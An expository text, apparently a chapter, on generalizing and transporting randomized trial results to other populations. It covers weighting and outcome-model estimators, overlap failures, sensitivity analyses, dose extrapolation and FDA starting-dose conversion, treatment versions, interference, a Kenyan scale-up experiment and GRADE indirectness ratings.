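Suppose the analyst leaves age out of her outcome model and predicts a 7.2% risk for everyone on the drug. The weighted risk among participants on the drug is 15.2%, so her predictions are too low by a weighted average of 8 points, and adding 8 to 7.2 gives the right answer. Suppose instead that her outcome model is right but she gives every participant the same weight. The errors then average zero in each age group, so the correction is zero and the estimate is still right. The combined estimate needs only one of the two models to be correct. If both are wrong, it may be wrong too, and Dahabreh and colleagues warn that with a wrong outcome model and very uneven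 weights it can do worse than the outcome model alone.

They compared the estimators on simulated trials, running each scenario 100,000 times. In one scenario, about 200 people from a cohort of 10,000 joined the trial, and those who would benefit more were more likely to join. The true effect among people who did not join was about 1, and the trial's unadjusted estimate was too high by 0.89 on average. The adjusted estimates were all close to the truth on average, but their variance across runs was 0.08 for the outcome model, 0.18 for a doubly robust estimator and 1.35 for the weighting formula above.

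That comparison favors the outcome model, because the analysts gave it the correct form. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (Frattini, Torkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test in which the form was incorrect. It simulated experiments on whether AI assistance helps people find defects in code, where the benefit shrank unevenly as reviewers gained experience. Experienced reviewers were less likely to take part, so the unadjusted trial result greatly overestimated the benefit in the target population. The outcome model, which fitted a straight line to each treatment group and averaged the predictions over the target population, came closest to the truth. Weighting again gave more scattered estimates.

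### The cost of unequal weights

Weighting is noisy because it makes the result depend on fewer people. In the heart-attack trial, the 200 old participants carry 70% of the total weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390

So for a question about this target, the 1,000 participants are equivalent to about 390. This figure is rough because it ignores that heart attacks are more common among older people, whose results therefore vary more. The trial's own estimate is a reduction of 3.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from just above 0 to 7.1. For the target, the estimate is 7.6 points, with an interval from about −0.8 to 16. The estimated reduction is about twice as large for the target, but the data no longer rule out that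 the drug has no effect. Outcome modeling would not help in this example, because with two age groups and no further assumptions it uses the same information.

Weighting on more covariates can shrink the effective sample size further. Suppose 80% of participants are men, compared with half of the target population, and that sex is unrelated to age. Weighting on sex as well as age cuts the effective sample size from 390 to about 250. If the drug reduces risk by the same number of percentage points in men and women of the same age, the analyst loses more than a third of her effective sample without reducing bias.

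Martin and colleagues build estimators that weight only on characteristics that both modify the effect and differ between the populations. They expect this to lower variance in most applications, though not all. But the approach requires knowing which characteristics modify the effect, and leaving out a real effect modifier brings back the bias that the weights were meant to remove.

### People the trial never enrolled

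Now suppose that the target is 30% young people, 50% old people aged up to 75 and 20% people over 75, and that the trial enrolled nobody over 75. The probability of being in the trial is then zero for people over 75, so the odds formula requires dividing by zero.

The software may give no warning. If the analyst's data have a single category for "old", she gets 7.6 points, which assumes that people of 85 respond like people of 70. If she uses three categories, no participant falls into the oldest one, and the weighted estimate becomes (0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 10)/0.8 = 7.0 points, which is correct only for the part of the target population under 76. If she models risk as a smooth function of age, the model will predict an 85-year-old's risk by extending the curve past the last data point.

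As Frattini and colleagues put it, no statistical method can recover the effect in a group that had no chance of being sampled. But the analyst can calculate how much that group could change the overall result. The effect in the whole target population is 5.6 + 0.2e points, where e is the unknown reduction among people over 75. If the drug does nothing for them, the overall reduction is 5.6 points. If it raises their risk by 10 points, the overall reduction is still 3.6 points, although doctors should then stop giving it to them. This range may be enough to set a policy for the whole population, but not to decide whether to treat an 80-year-old patient.

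An entry criterion creates this problem only if the characteristic it restricts is needed for exchangeability. In an example from Dahabreh and colleagues, a trial is restricted to certain places, but researchers may be willing to assume that location makes no difference once they have accounted for other covariates. That assumption is harder to make about age, kidney function or pregnancy. Entry criteria can also exclude a large share of the people who need treatment. According to *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials*, the criteria of past HIV trials would have ruled out 28% to 68% of the HIV-positive women in one American cohort. The same problem arises with a dose that nobody in the trial received.

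### Ratios and differences

In the heart-attack example, age modifies the drug's effect when the effect is measured as a difference in risk, because the drug prevents five times as many heart attacks per hundred old people as per hundred young people. But the risk on the drug is two thirds of the risk on placebo in both groups (4% against 6% in the young, 20% against 30% in the old), so age does not modify the effect when it is measured as a ratio. It is therefore fair to describe the same table as showing that the drug works equally well at all ages or that it works much better in the old.

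The scope of a finding therefore depends on how the finding is expressed. Suppose a treatment has a risk ratio of 0.8 in every population. Where 20% of untreated people have the event, the treatment lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, so doctors must treat 25 people to prevent one event. Where 5% do, it lowers the risk by 1 point, and they must treat 100. If the side effects are the same everywhere, the treatment could be worth taking in one population and not in the other, even though the risk ratio is the same in both. A cost-effectiveness model can also mislead if it uses an effect from the wrong population. *Decision-analytical models as causal models* (Korf, Hunink and colleagues, 2026) shows that a mismatch in effect modifiers for one of a model's inputs can bias its overall result.

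An analyst who knew that the heart drug's risk ratio was two thirds for everybody could calculate the 7.6-point reduction from the target's baseline risk of 22.8% alone, without weights or information about age. But arithmetic can't show that the ratio is stable. If baseline risks differ and the treatment has some effect, the ratio and the difference can't both stay constant. Whether the ratio is stable also depends on which event the analyst counts. In the example where the risk ratio is 0.8 in both populations, the ratio for *avoiding* the event is 84/80 = 1.05 in the high-risk population and 96/95 = 1.01 in the low-risk one.

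Ung and colleagues distinguish two assumptions. The first is that people with the same covariates have the same average outcome in both populations under each treatment, which is the exchangeability equation above. The second requires only that the difference between treatments be the same for these people. If people in the target population eat worse, and this adds 3 percentage points to everyone's risk whether or not they take the drug, the first assumption fails but the second still holds. They note that clinical intuition often favors carrying over differences or ratios rather than absolute risks.

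The weaker assumption, that differences between treatments carry over but average outcomes may not, requires more data. Ung and colleagues wanted to compare etanercept, a psoriasis drug, with placebo. One trial, ACCEPT, had compared etanercept with another drug, ustekinumab, and a second trial, PHOENIX 1, had compared ustekinumab with placebo. An analyst who assumes that average outcomes carry over can compare the etanercept group in ACCEPT directly with the placebo group in PHOENIX 1. If she assumes only that differences carry over, she also needs the ustekinumab groups from both trials. She adds the difference between etanercept and ustekinumab in ACCEPT to the difference between ustekinumab and placebo in PHOENIX 1, after adjusting for the mix of patients.

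### Two reanalyses

Cole and Stuart's *Generalizing evidence from randomized clinical trials to target populations* (2010) concerns ACTG 320, a trial of 1,156 American adults with HIV that began in 1996. Half received a three-drug combination that included a protease inhibitor, and half an older two-drug treatment. The target population was people newly infected with HIV in the United States in 2006. Trials run by the same research network had often recruited too few people from some groups, including African-American and Hispanic women and patients over 40 (*Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations*).

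Cole and Stuart modeled the probability of being in the trial given age, sex and race, and weighted each participant by the inverse of that probability. In the trial, the hazard ratio for AIDS or death was 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.77), so patients on the new combination developed AIDS or died at about half the rate of the others. After weighting, the hazard ratio was 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00), so the estimated reduction in the rate shrank from 49% to 43% and became much less certain.

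The reanalysis is more useful as an illustration of the method than as an estimate of what the drugs would have done in 2006. ACTG 320 admitted only people with advanced disease who had already taken zidovudine, an older HIV drug, for at least three months. Most newly infected people have neither characteristic, so matching the trial to them on age, sex and race does not adjust for what may be the largest difference between the two groups. If the drugs' benefit depends on the stage of the disease, both exchangeability and overlap fail.

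Dahabreh and colleagues had better data for a heart-surgery trial, the Coronary Artery Surgery Study. Its organizers invited 2,099 eligible patients to be randomized between surgery plus medical therapy and medical therapy alone. Only 780 agreed and 1,319 declined, but they recorded the same covariates for everyone, including severity of chest pain, the number of diseased vessels and how well the heart pumped. Dahabreh and colleagues wanted to estimate the effect surgery would have had on those who declined.

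| Estimate | 10-year deaths, surgery | 10-year deaths, medical therapy | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | 17.4% | 20.4% | −3.0 points (−8.7 to 2.7) |
| Those who declined, by outcome model | 18.9% | 20.1% | −1.3 points (−7.9 to 4.2) |
| Those who declined, by weighting | 18.2% | 20.1% | −1.9 points (−7.2 to 4.8) |
| Those who declined, by the doubly robust combination | 18.7% | 20.1% | −1.4 points (−7.3 to 4.7) |

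Adjustment changed little, because the patients who declined resembled those who agreed. The three adjusted estimates are also close to each other, which Dahabreh and colleagues take as a sign that the result doesn't depend on how they specified the models. This doesn't show that exchangeability holds, because all three estimators use the same covariates. If patients declined because of something that nobody recorded, all three would be wrong.

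### When an effect modifier is missing

A sensitivity analysis estimates how much a result would change if an assumption failed by a given amount. *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population* covers the simplest case, in which the trial measured a characteristic that the target's records lack. Suppose the heart drug's benefit is 3 points larger in smokers than in nonsmokers of the same age, and that after weighting for age, 20% of the trial smokes. The share of smokers in the target is unknown but surely between 10% and 40%. The estimate of 7.6 points then changes by 3 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.3 at one extreme and 3 × (0.40 − 0.20) = +0.6 at the other. The resulting range, a reduction of 7.3 to 8.2 points, is narrow enough that the missing data hardly matter. This calculation assumes that smoking adds the same 3 points to the benefit at every age. The paper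 also extends the method to more complicated models and to multiplicative effects.

The problem is harder when nobody measured the characteristic anywhere, or even thought of it. The analyst can then assume failures of exchangeability of different sizes, without naming a cause. In the heart-attack example, she might calculate how much less the old people in the target would have to benefit before the overall effect vanished. If the drug still lowered young people's risk by 2 points, it would have to *raise* old people's risk by about 0.9 points, when in the trial it lowered theirs by 10. This gives a specialist a definite claim to judge. If the specialist finds it hard to believe, the drug probably does some good overall. But the calculation leaves out chance, which is a large part of the uncertainty in a trial of this size.

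Some effect modifiers are features of places rather than people. In *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) try to predict the effect of microcredit (small loans to poor households) on household revenues in Bosnia and Herzegovina from trials in six other countries. Interest rates, loan sizes and promotion differed across the seven countries. In their model, the effect can depend on household characteristics such as age and education in any way, as long as the relationship is the same everywhere. The features of each place enter as simple additive terms.

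Six countries are too few to estimate every term in the model for Bosnia. They allow at most five independent comparisons, but the model has nine terms for the features of a place, so at least four combinations of those terms remain undetermined. Enrolling more households in the same countries would make each country's result more precise but would not add a comparison.

Boyarsky and colleagues explain the consequences with a two-site example, presented here with invented numbers. The effect is 2.0 at site A, which has small loans and little promotion, and 3.2 at site B, which has large loans and heavy promotion. Together, the two features raise the effect by 1.2, but the trials don't show how much each contributes. For a target population with large loans and little promotion, the effect could take any value, because a huge benefit from loan size could be offset by a huge harm from promotion.

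The analyst therefore adds restrictions and checks how they change the range of possible answers. If she assumes that neither feature can change the effect by more than 1 in either direction, then loan size must add between 0.2 and 1 to the effect, and the effect in the target lies between 2.2 and 3.0. With a limit of 0.6, the effect in the target is exactly 2.6. With a limit of 0.5, no pair of values adds up to 1.2, so the data contradict the assumption. She could also assume that interactions between features matter less than the features themselves, or that higher interest rates never increase the benefit. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding restrictions one at a time and reporting the range after each.

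In the same example, a target that lies twice as far from site A as site B does on both features has an estimated effect of exactly 2.0 + 2 × 1.2 = 4.4. This estimate needs no restriction, even though no trial has taken place under such conditions. Its precision comes entirely from the assumption that the effect changes linearly with the features, and Boyarsky and colleagues say that their analysis does not assess violations of that assumption. The analysis also does not cover unmeasured personal characteristics. A complete sensitivity analysis would have to vary both the linearity assumption and these characteristics.

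### Checks against what happened

Simulations show that the estimators work when their assumptions hold. To find out whether the assumptions hold often enough in practice, researchers need to compare the prediction with outcomes from the target population. Boyarsky and colleagues' microcredit data allow this in principle, because each country they leave out had its own trial. In their analysis, the same restriction could narrow the range substantially for one country and leave it wide for another, depending on which conditions the remaining trials had covered.

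In one encouraging case, researchers compared patients starting identical HIV drug combinations in two ACTG trials and at 15 sites that followed patients in ordinary care. In both settings, the odds of treatment failure at 24 weeks were roughly half as high for patients on efavirenz as for those on abacavir. aidsmap's *First-line HIV treatment works just as well in routine care* quotes the researchers' conclusion that this suggests the trial results are generalizable. The ratio carried over without any reweighting. However, the comparison in ordinary care wasn't randomized, so two errors could in theory have cancelled out.

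*Using Synergies between Survey Statistics and Causal Inference to Improve Transportability*, by Elliott, Carrol and colleagues, compares patients in the PAC-Man trial with patients treated in ordinary care. The trial tested a heart-monitoring catheter on 1,013 intensive care patients in 65 British units, with death in hospital as the outcome. The comparison group came from a national database and included 1,052 patients who met the trial's criteria and had received the catheter in ordinary care. Of these patients, 41% were in a teaching hospital, compared with 22% of the trial's patients.

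The estimated effect of the catheter on those who received it in the trial was −4.3 percentage points (95% interval −9.5 to 1.0). Weighting the trial to match the database changed the estimate to 0.2 points. A method that instead predicted outcomes, and also used the outcomes in the database, gave 6.8 points (−1.2 to 14.8). All three intervals include zero, but the two methods' estimates differ by 6.6 points, which is larger than the effect estimated in the trial.

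Because the database recorded outcomes for patients with the catheter, Elliott and colleagues could test part of the exchangeability assumption. These patients seemed to do worse in ordinary care than similar patients in the trial, by an average of 8.4 points after adjustment for age, severity of illness, type of hospital and other covariates. The evidence for this gap is weak, since chance could plausibly explain it. If the gap is real, its effect on the estimate depends on how patients without the catheter did in ordinary care, and the database had no suitable comparison group for them. If they also did worse by the same amount, the gap cancels out and the estimate remains 6.8 points. If they did not do worse, Elliott and colleagues' corrected estimate is 15.1 points.

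## Limits of dose, setting and treatment version

Patients with a catheter seemed to do worse in ordinary care than similar patients in the PAC-Man trial. One possible reason is that staff used the catheter differently in the two settings. Weighting can't correct for a difference in treatment, because it only changes how much each participant counts.

A new dose is the simplest case. Suppose a doctor asks what 3 mg of dulaglutide a week would do for a 14-year-old whose blood sugar stays high on 1.5 mg. Every participant in the youth trial took 0.75 mg, 1.5 mg or a placebo, so reweighting the participants cannot produce a result for 3 mg. Causal notation doesn't supply one either. P(y | do(x)) is a separate quantity for each value of x, and the arrow from dose to outcome in a causal diagram does not restrict the shape of the relationship, so the diagram puts no limits on P(y | do(3)).

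The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) treats the absence of a treatment version from the data as a failure of positivity. This differs from a lack of overlap among people, where the trial is missing a kind of person, because here nobody in the data received the treatment. In the book's example, an analyst wants to estimate the effect of a heart transplant by a surgeon who has performed at least ten in the past five years, but all the surgeons in the data have performed between five and nine. The analyst can do so only by assuming that the extra experience makes no difference. That may be reasonable if surgeons stop improving after five transplants, but it would be hard to defend if the surgeons in the data had each performed only one.

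### Between the tested doses and beyond them

Estimating the effect of a dose between two tested doses is interpolation, and estimating the effect of a dose outside the tested range is extrapolation. Interpolation can often rely on a weaker assumption. If a larger dose of dulaglutide always lowers blood sugar at least as much as a smaller one, then the effect of 1 mg lies between the effects of 0.75 and 1.5 mg. For 3 mg, the same assumption implies only that the drug works at least as well as it does at 1.5 mg. It puts no upper limit on the benefit or the side effects.

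Even this assumption fails for some substances. Vitamin A, for example, prevents blindness in people who lack it and damages the liver in people who take far too much.

Interpolation can also give a range too wide to be useful. Studies of toxic chemicals usually have an unexposed control group, so an untested low dose lies between two tested doses, zero and the lowest dose given. If harm never decreases as the dose rises, the risk at the low dose is between the risks at those two doses. But when the lowest dose given harms one animal in six, that range doesn't help a regulator who is worried about harm to one person in a thousand.

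### Two curves for the same data

Suppose researchers give a chemical to groups of 100 mice and count how many develop liver damage. They then fit two curves to the invented results below, where d is the daily dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. On the linear curve, every milligram adds the same amount of risk:

risk = 0.35d percent

On the threshold curve, nothing happens up to 10 mg/kg and the risk then rises slightly faster:

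risk = 0 if d ≤ 10, and 0.4(d − 10) percent if d > 10

| Dose (mg/kg) | Mice with liver damage, out of 100 | Linear curve | Threshold curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 16 | 17.5 | 16 |
| 75 | 26 | 26.3 | 26 |
| 100 | 36 | 35 | 36 |
| 2 | Not tested | 0.7 | 0 |

Both curves come within 1.5 mice of every count, and chance alone would often shift a count by three or four. The data therefore give almost no reason to prefer one curve over the other. At 2 mg/kg, though, the linear curve predicts 7,000 cases among a million exposed animals, while the threshold curve predicts none.

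Repeating the experiment at the same high doses would distinguish the curves only slowly, because they nearly coincide there. Testing another 100 mice at 2 mg/kg would be almost useless, because about half of such groups would contain no cases even if the linear curve is right. The best dose to test is 10 mg/kg, where the curves are furthest apart. The linear curve predicts a risk of 3.5% there, so a group of 100 would have only about a 3% chance of containing no cases. Finding no cases would be strong evidence against the linear curve, but it wouldn't prove that a threshold exists. If the true risk at 10 mg/kg were 1%, more than a third of such groups would also contain no cases.

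Evidence about the mechanism could help more than another count. If the liver breaks the chemical down completely until an enzyme reaches its capacity, a threshold is plausible, and researchers could check this by measuring the chemical in the blood at low doses. If a single molecule can damage DNA, harm proportional to the dose is more plausible. A causal diagram does not show which of these mechanisms applies.

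Even if every animal has a threshold, the population may not. If individual mice had thresholds spread evenly from 0 to about 286 mg/kg, the share harmed would rise by 0.35 percentage points per mg/kg, exactly as on the linear curve. The two curves then differ mainly in whether any animals are sensitive enough to be harmed below 10 mg/kg. For people, the answer may depend on effect modifiers such as infancy and liver disease, so it may differ between populations.

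### Hazard and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions, while risk is the probability of harm at a particular exposure. The mouse experiment shows that the chemical is a hazard to mice. Both curves are consistent with that, but they give different risks at 2 mg/kg. The generic statement "this chemical causes liver damage" describes the hazard and leaves out the exposure, so someone who drinks water with a trace of the chemical can't tell from the statement whether to worry.

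Spironolactone is also a hazard because it can cause severe hyperkalemia, but the risk was only 2% in RALES, which excluded some patients and tested participants' blood regularly. Presenting the hazard as if it were the risk would scare patients away from a useful drug, but the 2% figure would understate the risk for patients whose blood isn't tested.

Toxicologists often summarize an animal study by its no observed adverse effect level (NOAEL). In *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines this as the highest dose that does not significantly increase adverse effects compared with a control group. The invented experiment has no such dose, because damage was clearly more common at every dose tested. If researchers added 100 mice at 2 mg/kg and saw no damage, the NOAEL would be 2 mg/kg. But they could easily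 see no damage even if the linear curve were right and the dose harmed seven mice in a thousand. The NOAEL depends on which doses the researchers chose and how many animals they used, so it doesn't measure a threshold. The FDA asks evaluators to count biologically significant effects even when they are not statistically significant, but this doesn't help when a small group has no cases by chance.

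### From a mouse to a person

Now suppose 50 mg/kg is the NOAEL of a new drug in mice, and a company wants to give the drug to people for the first time. The same dose per kilogram would be 3 grams for a 60-kilogram person. The FDA normally recommends matching doses by body surface area instead. Small animals have more surface area per kilogram, so the same dose per kilogram is a smaller dose per square meter in a mouse than in a person.

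The conversion uses a factor called km, the number of kilograms of body weight per square meter of surface. It is 3 for a mouse and 37 for an adult human:

50 mg/kg × 3 = 150 mg/m²

150 mg/m² ÷ 37 ≈ 4 mg/kg

For a 60-kilogram person, that is about 243 mg. The FDA's table also combines the two steps into a single division by 12.3, which gives the same answer.

This calculation assumes that equal doses per square meter have equal effects in the two species. The original support came from cancer drugs, in studies from 1966 and 1970. Doses that killed a tenth of rodents, and the highest doses that larger animals tolerated, tracked the highest doses that patients tolerated once researchers expressed them all per square meter. But later analyses of the same drugs found that a different rule fitted better. The rules are all versions of one formula:

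human dose = animal dose × (animal weight / human weight)^(1 − b)

Surface area corresponds to b = 0.67, the better-fitting rule to b = 0.75 and equal doses per kilogram to b = 1. These rules convert 50 mg/kg in a 20-gram mouse to about 3.6, 6.8 and 50 mg/kg in a 60-kilogram person. The FDA kept surface area partly because it gives a lower and therefore safer starting dose, and noted that no data showed which rule was best for NOAELs. That is a sensible way to protect volunteers, but 4 mg/kg isn't necessarily the best estimate of the human dose with the same effect.

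Some drugs need a different rule. For very large proteins injected into the blood, the guidance converts doses by body weight. For a cream whose harm is limited to the skin it touches, it compares the amount or concentration at the site.

Companies usually test more than one species, and by default they use the one with the lowest human equivalent dose. If the NOAEL were 50 mg/kg in mice, 20 in rats and 15 in dogs, the human equivalent doses would be about 4.1, 3.2 and 8.1 mg/kg. The rat result would set the limit, even though the dogs had the lowest NOAEL per kilogram.

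If only the mouse result is used, the next step is to divide 4 mg/kg by a safety factor, normally at least 10. A factor of 10 gives 0.4 mg/kg, or about 24 mg. The factor is needed because people may be more sensitive than the animals, absorb the drug differently or suffer harms that are hard to detect in an animal, such as headaches. The FDA describes 10 as a historically accepted value and does not derive it from data. It advises a larger factor if harm rises steeply with dose, if the damage is irreversible, or if the animal study used few and widely spaced doses. A smaller factor may be enough for a drug from a well-understood class. The result is an upper limit on the first dose for healthy adult volunteers. It doesn't predict which dose will work or imply that 1 mg/kg would hurt anyone.

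In a selection diagram for mice and people, S nodes would point to nearly every variable, including the outcome, so the mouse data alone could not determine the effect in people. Body-surface conversion fills this gap with an outside assumption that P*(y | do(4)) in people is about the same as P(y | do(50)) in mice. The notation makes this assumption explicit, but the evidence for it has to come from pharmacology.

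### One name, several treatments

A label such as "heart transplant" or "blood tests" can cover several versions of a treatment with different effects. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) gives the example of "prevention of obesity", which people can attempt in many ways. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Some mothers stop within three months, others continue, and some also use formula, so the average effect on the babies' weight depends on what the mothers in the study did afterward.

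Two randomized trials with identical protocols and identical patients can produce different results if they assign versions of the treatment differently. In an example from *Causal Inference*, the protocol for an operation doesn't specify which surgeons operate on which patients. In one trial, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients, while in the other, surgeons are assigned without regard to risk or experience. Suppose that in both trials half the patients are high-risk and experienced surgeons perform half the operations. Low-risk patients have a 2% risk of death with any surgeon, while high-risk patients have a 4% risk with an experienced surgeon and 30% with an inexperienced one. The first trial's death rate is (4 + 2)/2 = 3%. In the second, high-risk patients have an average risk of 17%, so the death rate is (17 + 2)/2 = 9.5%.

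These trials would look the same in a table of patient characteristics and in a table of the surgeons' experience. Korf and colleagues mention that a result can carry over even when versions of the treatment differ in effect, as long as the study and the target have the same mix of versions. The surgeon example shows that the mix has to match within each group of patients as well as overall.

The formal theory can handle treatment versions that researchers have recorded. Pearl and Bareinboim treat predicting one version's effect from experiments with another as a special case of transportability. The analyst adds the surgeon's experience to the diagram and points an S node at it. She can then weight the trial's results for each pairing of patient and surgeon by how often that pairing occurs in the target. But the trial randomized the operation, not the surgeon. If experienced surgeons took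 on patients who were sicker in ways that nobody recorded, a comparison of surgeons within the trial would be confounded, just as it would be in ordinary records.

When nobody has recorded the versions of a treatment, statistical methods can help only with a further assumption. *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026) infers hidden groups from the data, but interpreting these as treatment versions requires assuming that they correspond to real groups.

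No protocol can specify everything, and most details don't matter. *Causal Inference* points out that a study of exercise needn't say whether people run clockwise or counterclockwise around a park. Experts decide which details to leave out based on what they know at the time. Later research can prove them wrong, and a diagram can't help with a detail that nobody thought to include.

### When one person's treatment affects another

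Interference occurs when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. Vaccination is the standard example. Suppose a virus infects 10% of unvaccinated people in a town each winter, and a trial of a few hundred residents finds that a vaccine lowers the risk to 5%. The town then vaccinates 80% of its residents, and the virus hardly spreads. The risk falls to 1% for unvaccinated people and 0.5% for vaccinated people, so the overall risk is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.6%.

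The vaccination campaign has therefore prevented 9.4 infections per 100 residents. Applying the trial's 5-percentage-point reduction to the 80% who got the vaccine would give only 0.8 × 5 = 4 per 100. The trial's result was correct for a town in which almost nobody else had the vaccine, but one more resident who gets vaccinated now would reduce their risk by only half a percentage point.

Potential outcomes can represent this if each one depends on both the person's own treatment and the share of other people treated. That share acts like a dose, and the trial tested only a share close to zero, not 80%. Weighting the participants cannot supply the missing result. Researchers could instead randomize whole towns to different levels of coverage, or model how the virus spreads, which requires knowing who meets whom and how infectious the virus is.

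### Delivery by a charity and by a government

Expanding a program can change it in other ways. A pilot may hire a few dozen good teachers without anyone objecting, while a national program may have to recruit less suitable people, and it may overload the officials who run it or provoke political opposition.

*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a program that had worked when charities ran it would also work when a government ran it. Earlier trials had found that pupils learned more when schools hired an extra teacher on a short contract, which the school could decline to renew if the teacher performed badly. The researchers randomly divided 192 public primary schools with high pupil-teacher ratios into three groups of 64. Each school in the first group got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision,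 each school in the second got one through the government on an identical contract, and schools in the third got none. The program ran from June 2010 to October 2011, and then pupils took tests in English and math.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations of test scores. A gain of 0.18 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 57th percentile.

| Adjustment for earlier scores | Charity | Government | Difference (approximate 95% interval) |
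|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 (−0.20 to 0.26) |
| Each school's average score before the program | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 (−0.02 to 0.35) |
| Each school compared with itself over time | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 (0.01 to 0.38) |

Bold and colleagues prefer the adjusted estimates because the schools in the government group happened to have higher scores before the program began. They checked the randomization and the test data for errors and found no cause for concern, so the adjustment is reasonable, but their conclusion depends on it. Their summary that the government's teachers had "zero impact" is too strong, because the interval for the government estimate in the second row, roughly −0.16 to 0.20, includes the charity's 0.18.

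*The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that promotes trials of this kind, reports gains in both English and math in the charity's schools. After adjustment for earlier scores, the gain was 0.20 in English but only 0.09 in math, and the math gain was not statistically significant.

Teachers' qualifications explained little of the gap between the two groups, so if the gap is real, it probably has another cause. Teachers in the government's schools waited an average of three months for late pay, compared with two in the charity's. Monitors visited 85% of the government's schools and 96% of the charity's. In October 2010, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union sued and went on strike, and in September 2011 the government gave them all permanent jobs. The deal didn't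 cover teachers in the experiment, but 38% of those hired through the government thought the union represented their interests, compared with 15% of those hired through the charity. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to fear that the school won't renew her contract.

In the government's schools, test scores improved less where the teacher had contact with the union or worked alongside one of the 18,000. The charity's schools showed no such pattern. Bold and colleagues estimate that the political reaction accounts for about half the gap. This part of the evidence is weaker because they did not randomize which teachers had contact with the union, and the estimates were only marginally significant.

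Concluding that governments can't run such programs would be an overgeneralization. The experiment also varied pay, who did the hiring, and whether parents and staff on the school's management committee were trained to oversee the teacher. With high pay, central hiring and training, the government's teachers raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations. With high pay and central hiring but no training, the estimate was −0.25 and not significant. Each estimate comes from only four schools, so neither is reliable alone. But the national program left out the training, so it most resembled the version with the worse result.

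Reweighting a charity's trial could not have answered the government's question, even with perfect data on the pupils, because the government would not have been the employer in any of the trial's schools. Bold and colleagues got an answer by randomizing who delivered the program. They couldn't randomize the national expansion, which affected both groups, so separating the expansion's effect from the effect of ordinary government management requires knowledge of Kenyan schools and politics. The expansion also broke one of Korf and colleagues' conditions for applying a study's result elsewhere, that people in the study and people in the target population do not affect each other.

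### Effects that change over time

The length of a treatment works like a dose and limits how far a finding applies. To compare their program with earlier ones, Bold and colleagues converted the charity's gain of 0.18 over 17 months into about 0.25 per pupil per year, adjusting for pupils who did not have the extra teacher for the whole period. They warn that this assumes learning rises in proportion to time with the teacher. If the first few months help most, the yearly figure is too high for a longer program.

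A trial's date can also limit how far its result applies. Beta-blockers, which slow the heart, reduced deaths after a heart attack in trials from the 1970s and 1980s. Since then, hospitals have started to reopen blocked arteries within hours and to prescribe statins and drugs that prevent clots. In recent trials among patients whose hearts still pumped well, beta-blockers have had a much smaller benefit, or none that researchers could detect.

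Better care lowers the baseline risk of death, so a drug's benefit in percentage points can shrink even if its risk ratio stays the same. But the ratio may change as well. Reopening a blocked artery quickly leaves less scar tissue in the heart. Scars can cause the dangerous rhythms that beta-blockers help prevent, so with less scarring the drugs may prevent a smaller share of deaths.

In the formal theory, patients at a later date are another target population. *Transporting randomized trial results to estimate counterfactual survival functions in target populations* explicitly allows the target to come from a different time. If some patients in an old trial had already received the newer care, the analyst could give their results more weight. The early beta-blocker trials took place before that care was common, so they had few or no such patients to reweight. Cardiologists can say which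 changes in care are likely to matter, but measuring how much requires a new trial.

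## Judging scope when no causal diagram is available

Panels that write treatment guidelines can't wait for a new trial of every existing drug, and they rarely draw causal diagrams. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system in which reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence on each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for any of five problems: risk of bias, imprecise estimates, unexplained inconsistency between studies, signs that some studies were never published, and indirectness, which is a mismatch between the question and the studies.

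*Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how reviewers judge indirectness. They first write down the population, intervention, comparison and outcome of interest. They then compare each with the studies as carried out, which may differ from the plan. If investigators wanted patients at every level of risk but enrolled only low-risk ones, the trial is direct evidence only about low-risk patients. For each substantial mismatch, reviewers judge how likely it is to change the size of the effect substantially. If such a change is likely, they lower the certainty rating by one level, or sometimes two.

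### One question compared with one trial

Suppose a panel wants to know whether young people with type 2 diabetes should add dulaglutide or more insulin to their treatment for the next several years to prevent eye and kidney damage. The best available evidence is the trial in 154 youths.

| Element | The panel's question | The trial | Would the effect differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | All youths aged 10 to 17 with the disease | The same ages, but only those above the 85th percentile of body mass | Probably not |
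| Intervention | 1.5 mg a week for years | 0.75 or 1.5 mg a week, for 26 weeks against placebo | Possibly |
| Comparison | More insulin | Placebo | Very likely |
| Outcome | Eye and kidney damage | Glycated hemoglobin | Quite likely |

Guyatt and colleagues consider differences in population the least likely to justify a lower rating, and nothing suggests that dulaglutide works differently in thinner youths. Differences in the intervention come next, and here the duration is a concern because glycated hemoglobin tended to rise again after the first 26 weeks.

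The comparison with placebo is a bigger problem. Insulin also lowers blood sugar, so dulaglutide's advantage over extra insulin is probably smaller than its 1.4-point advantage over placebo. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review that had the same problem with burosumab, a drug for a rare disorder of phosphate metabolism. The reviewers had only a placebo trial, so they treated its result as the largest advantage burosumab could have over standard treatment and lowered the rating by one level.

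Outcomes are the most common reason for a lower rating. Glycated hemoglobin is a surrogate for the damage that patients care about, and treatments that improve a surrogate often help less than expected when a trial measures the real outcome. Guyatt and colleagues' list of surrogates includes blood glucose in diabetes. A panel could reasonably lower the rating by two levels for indirectness, from high to low, and then lower it again because the trial was small.

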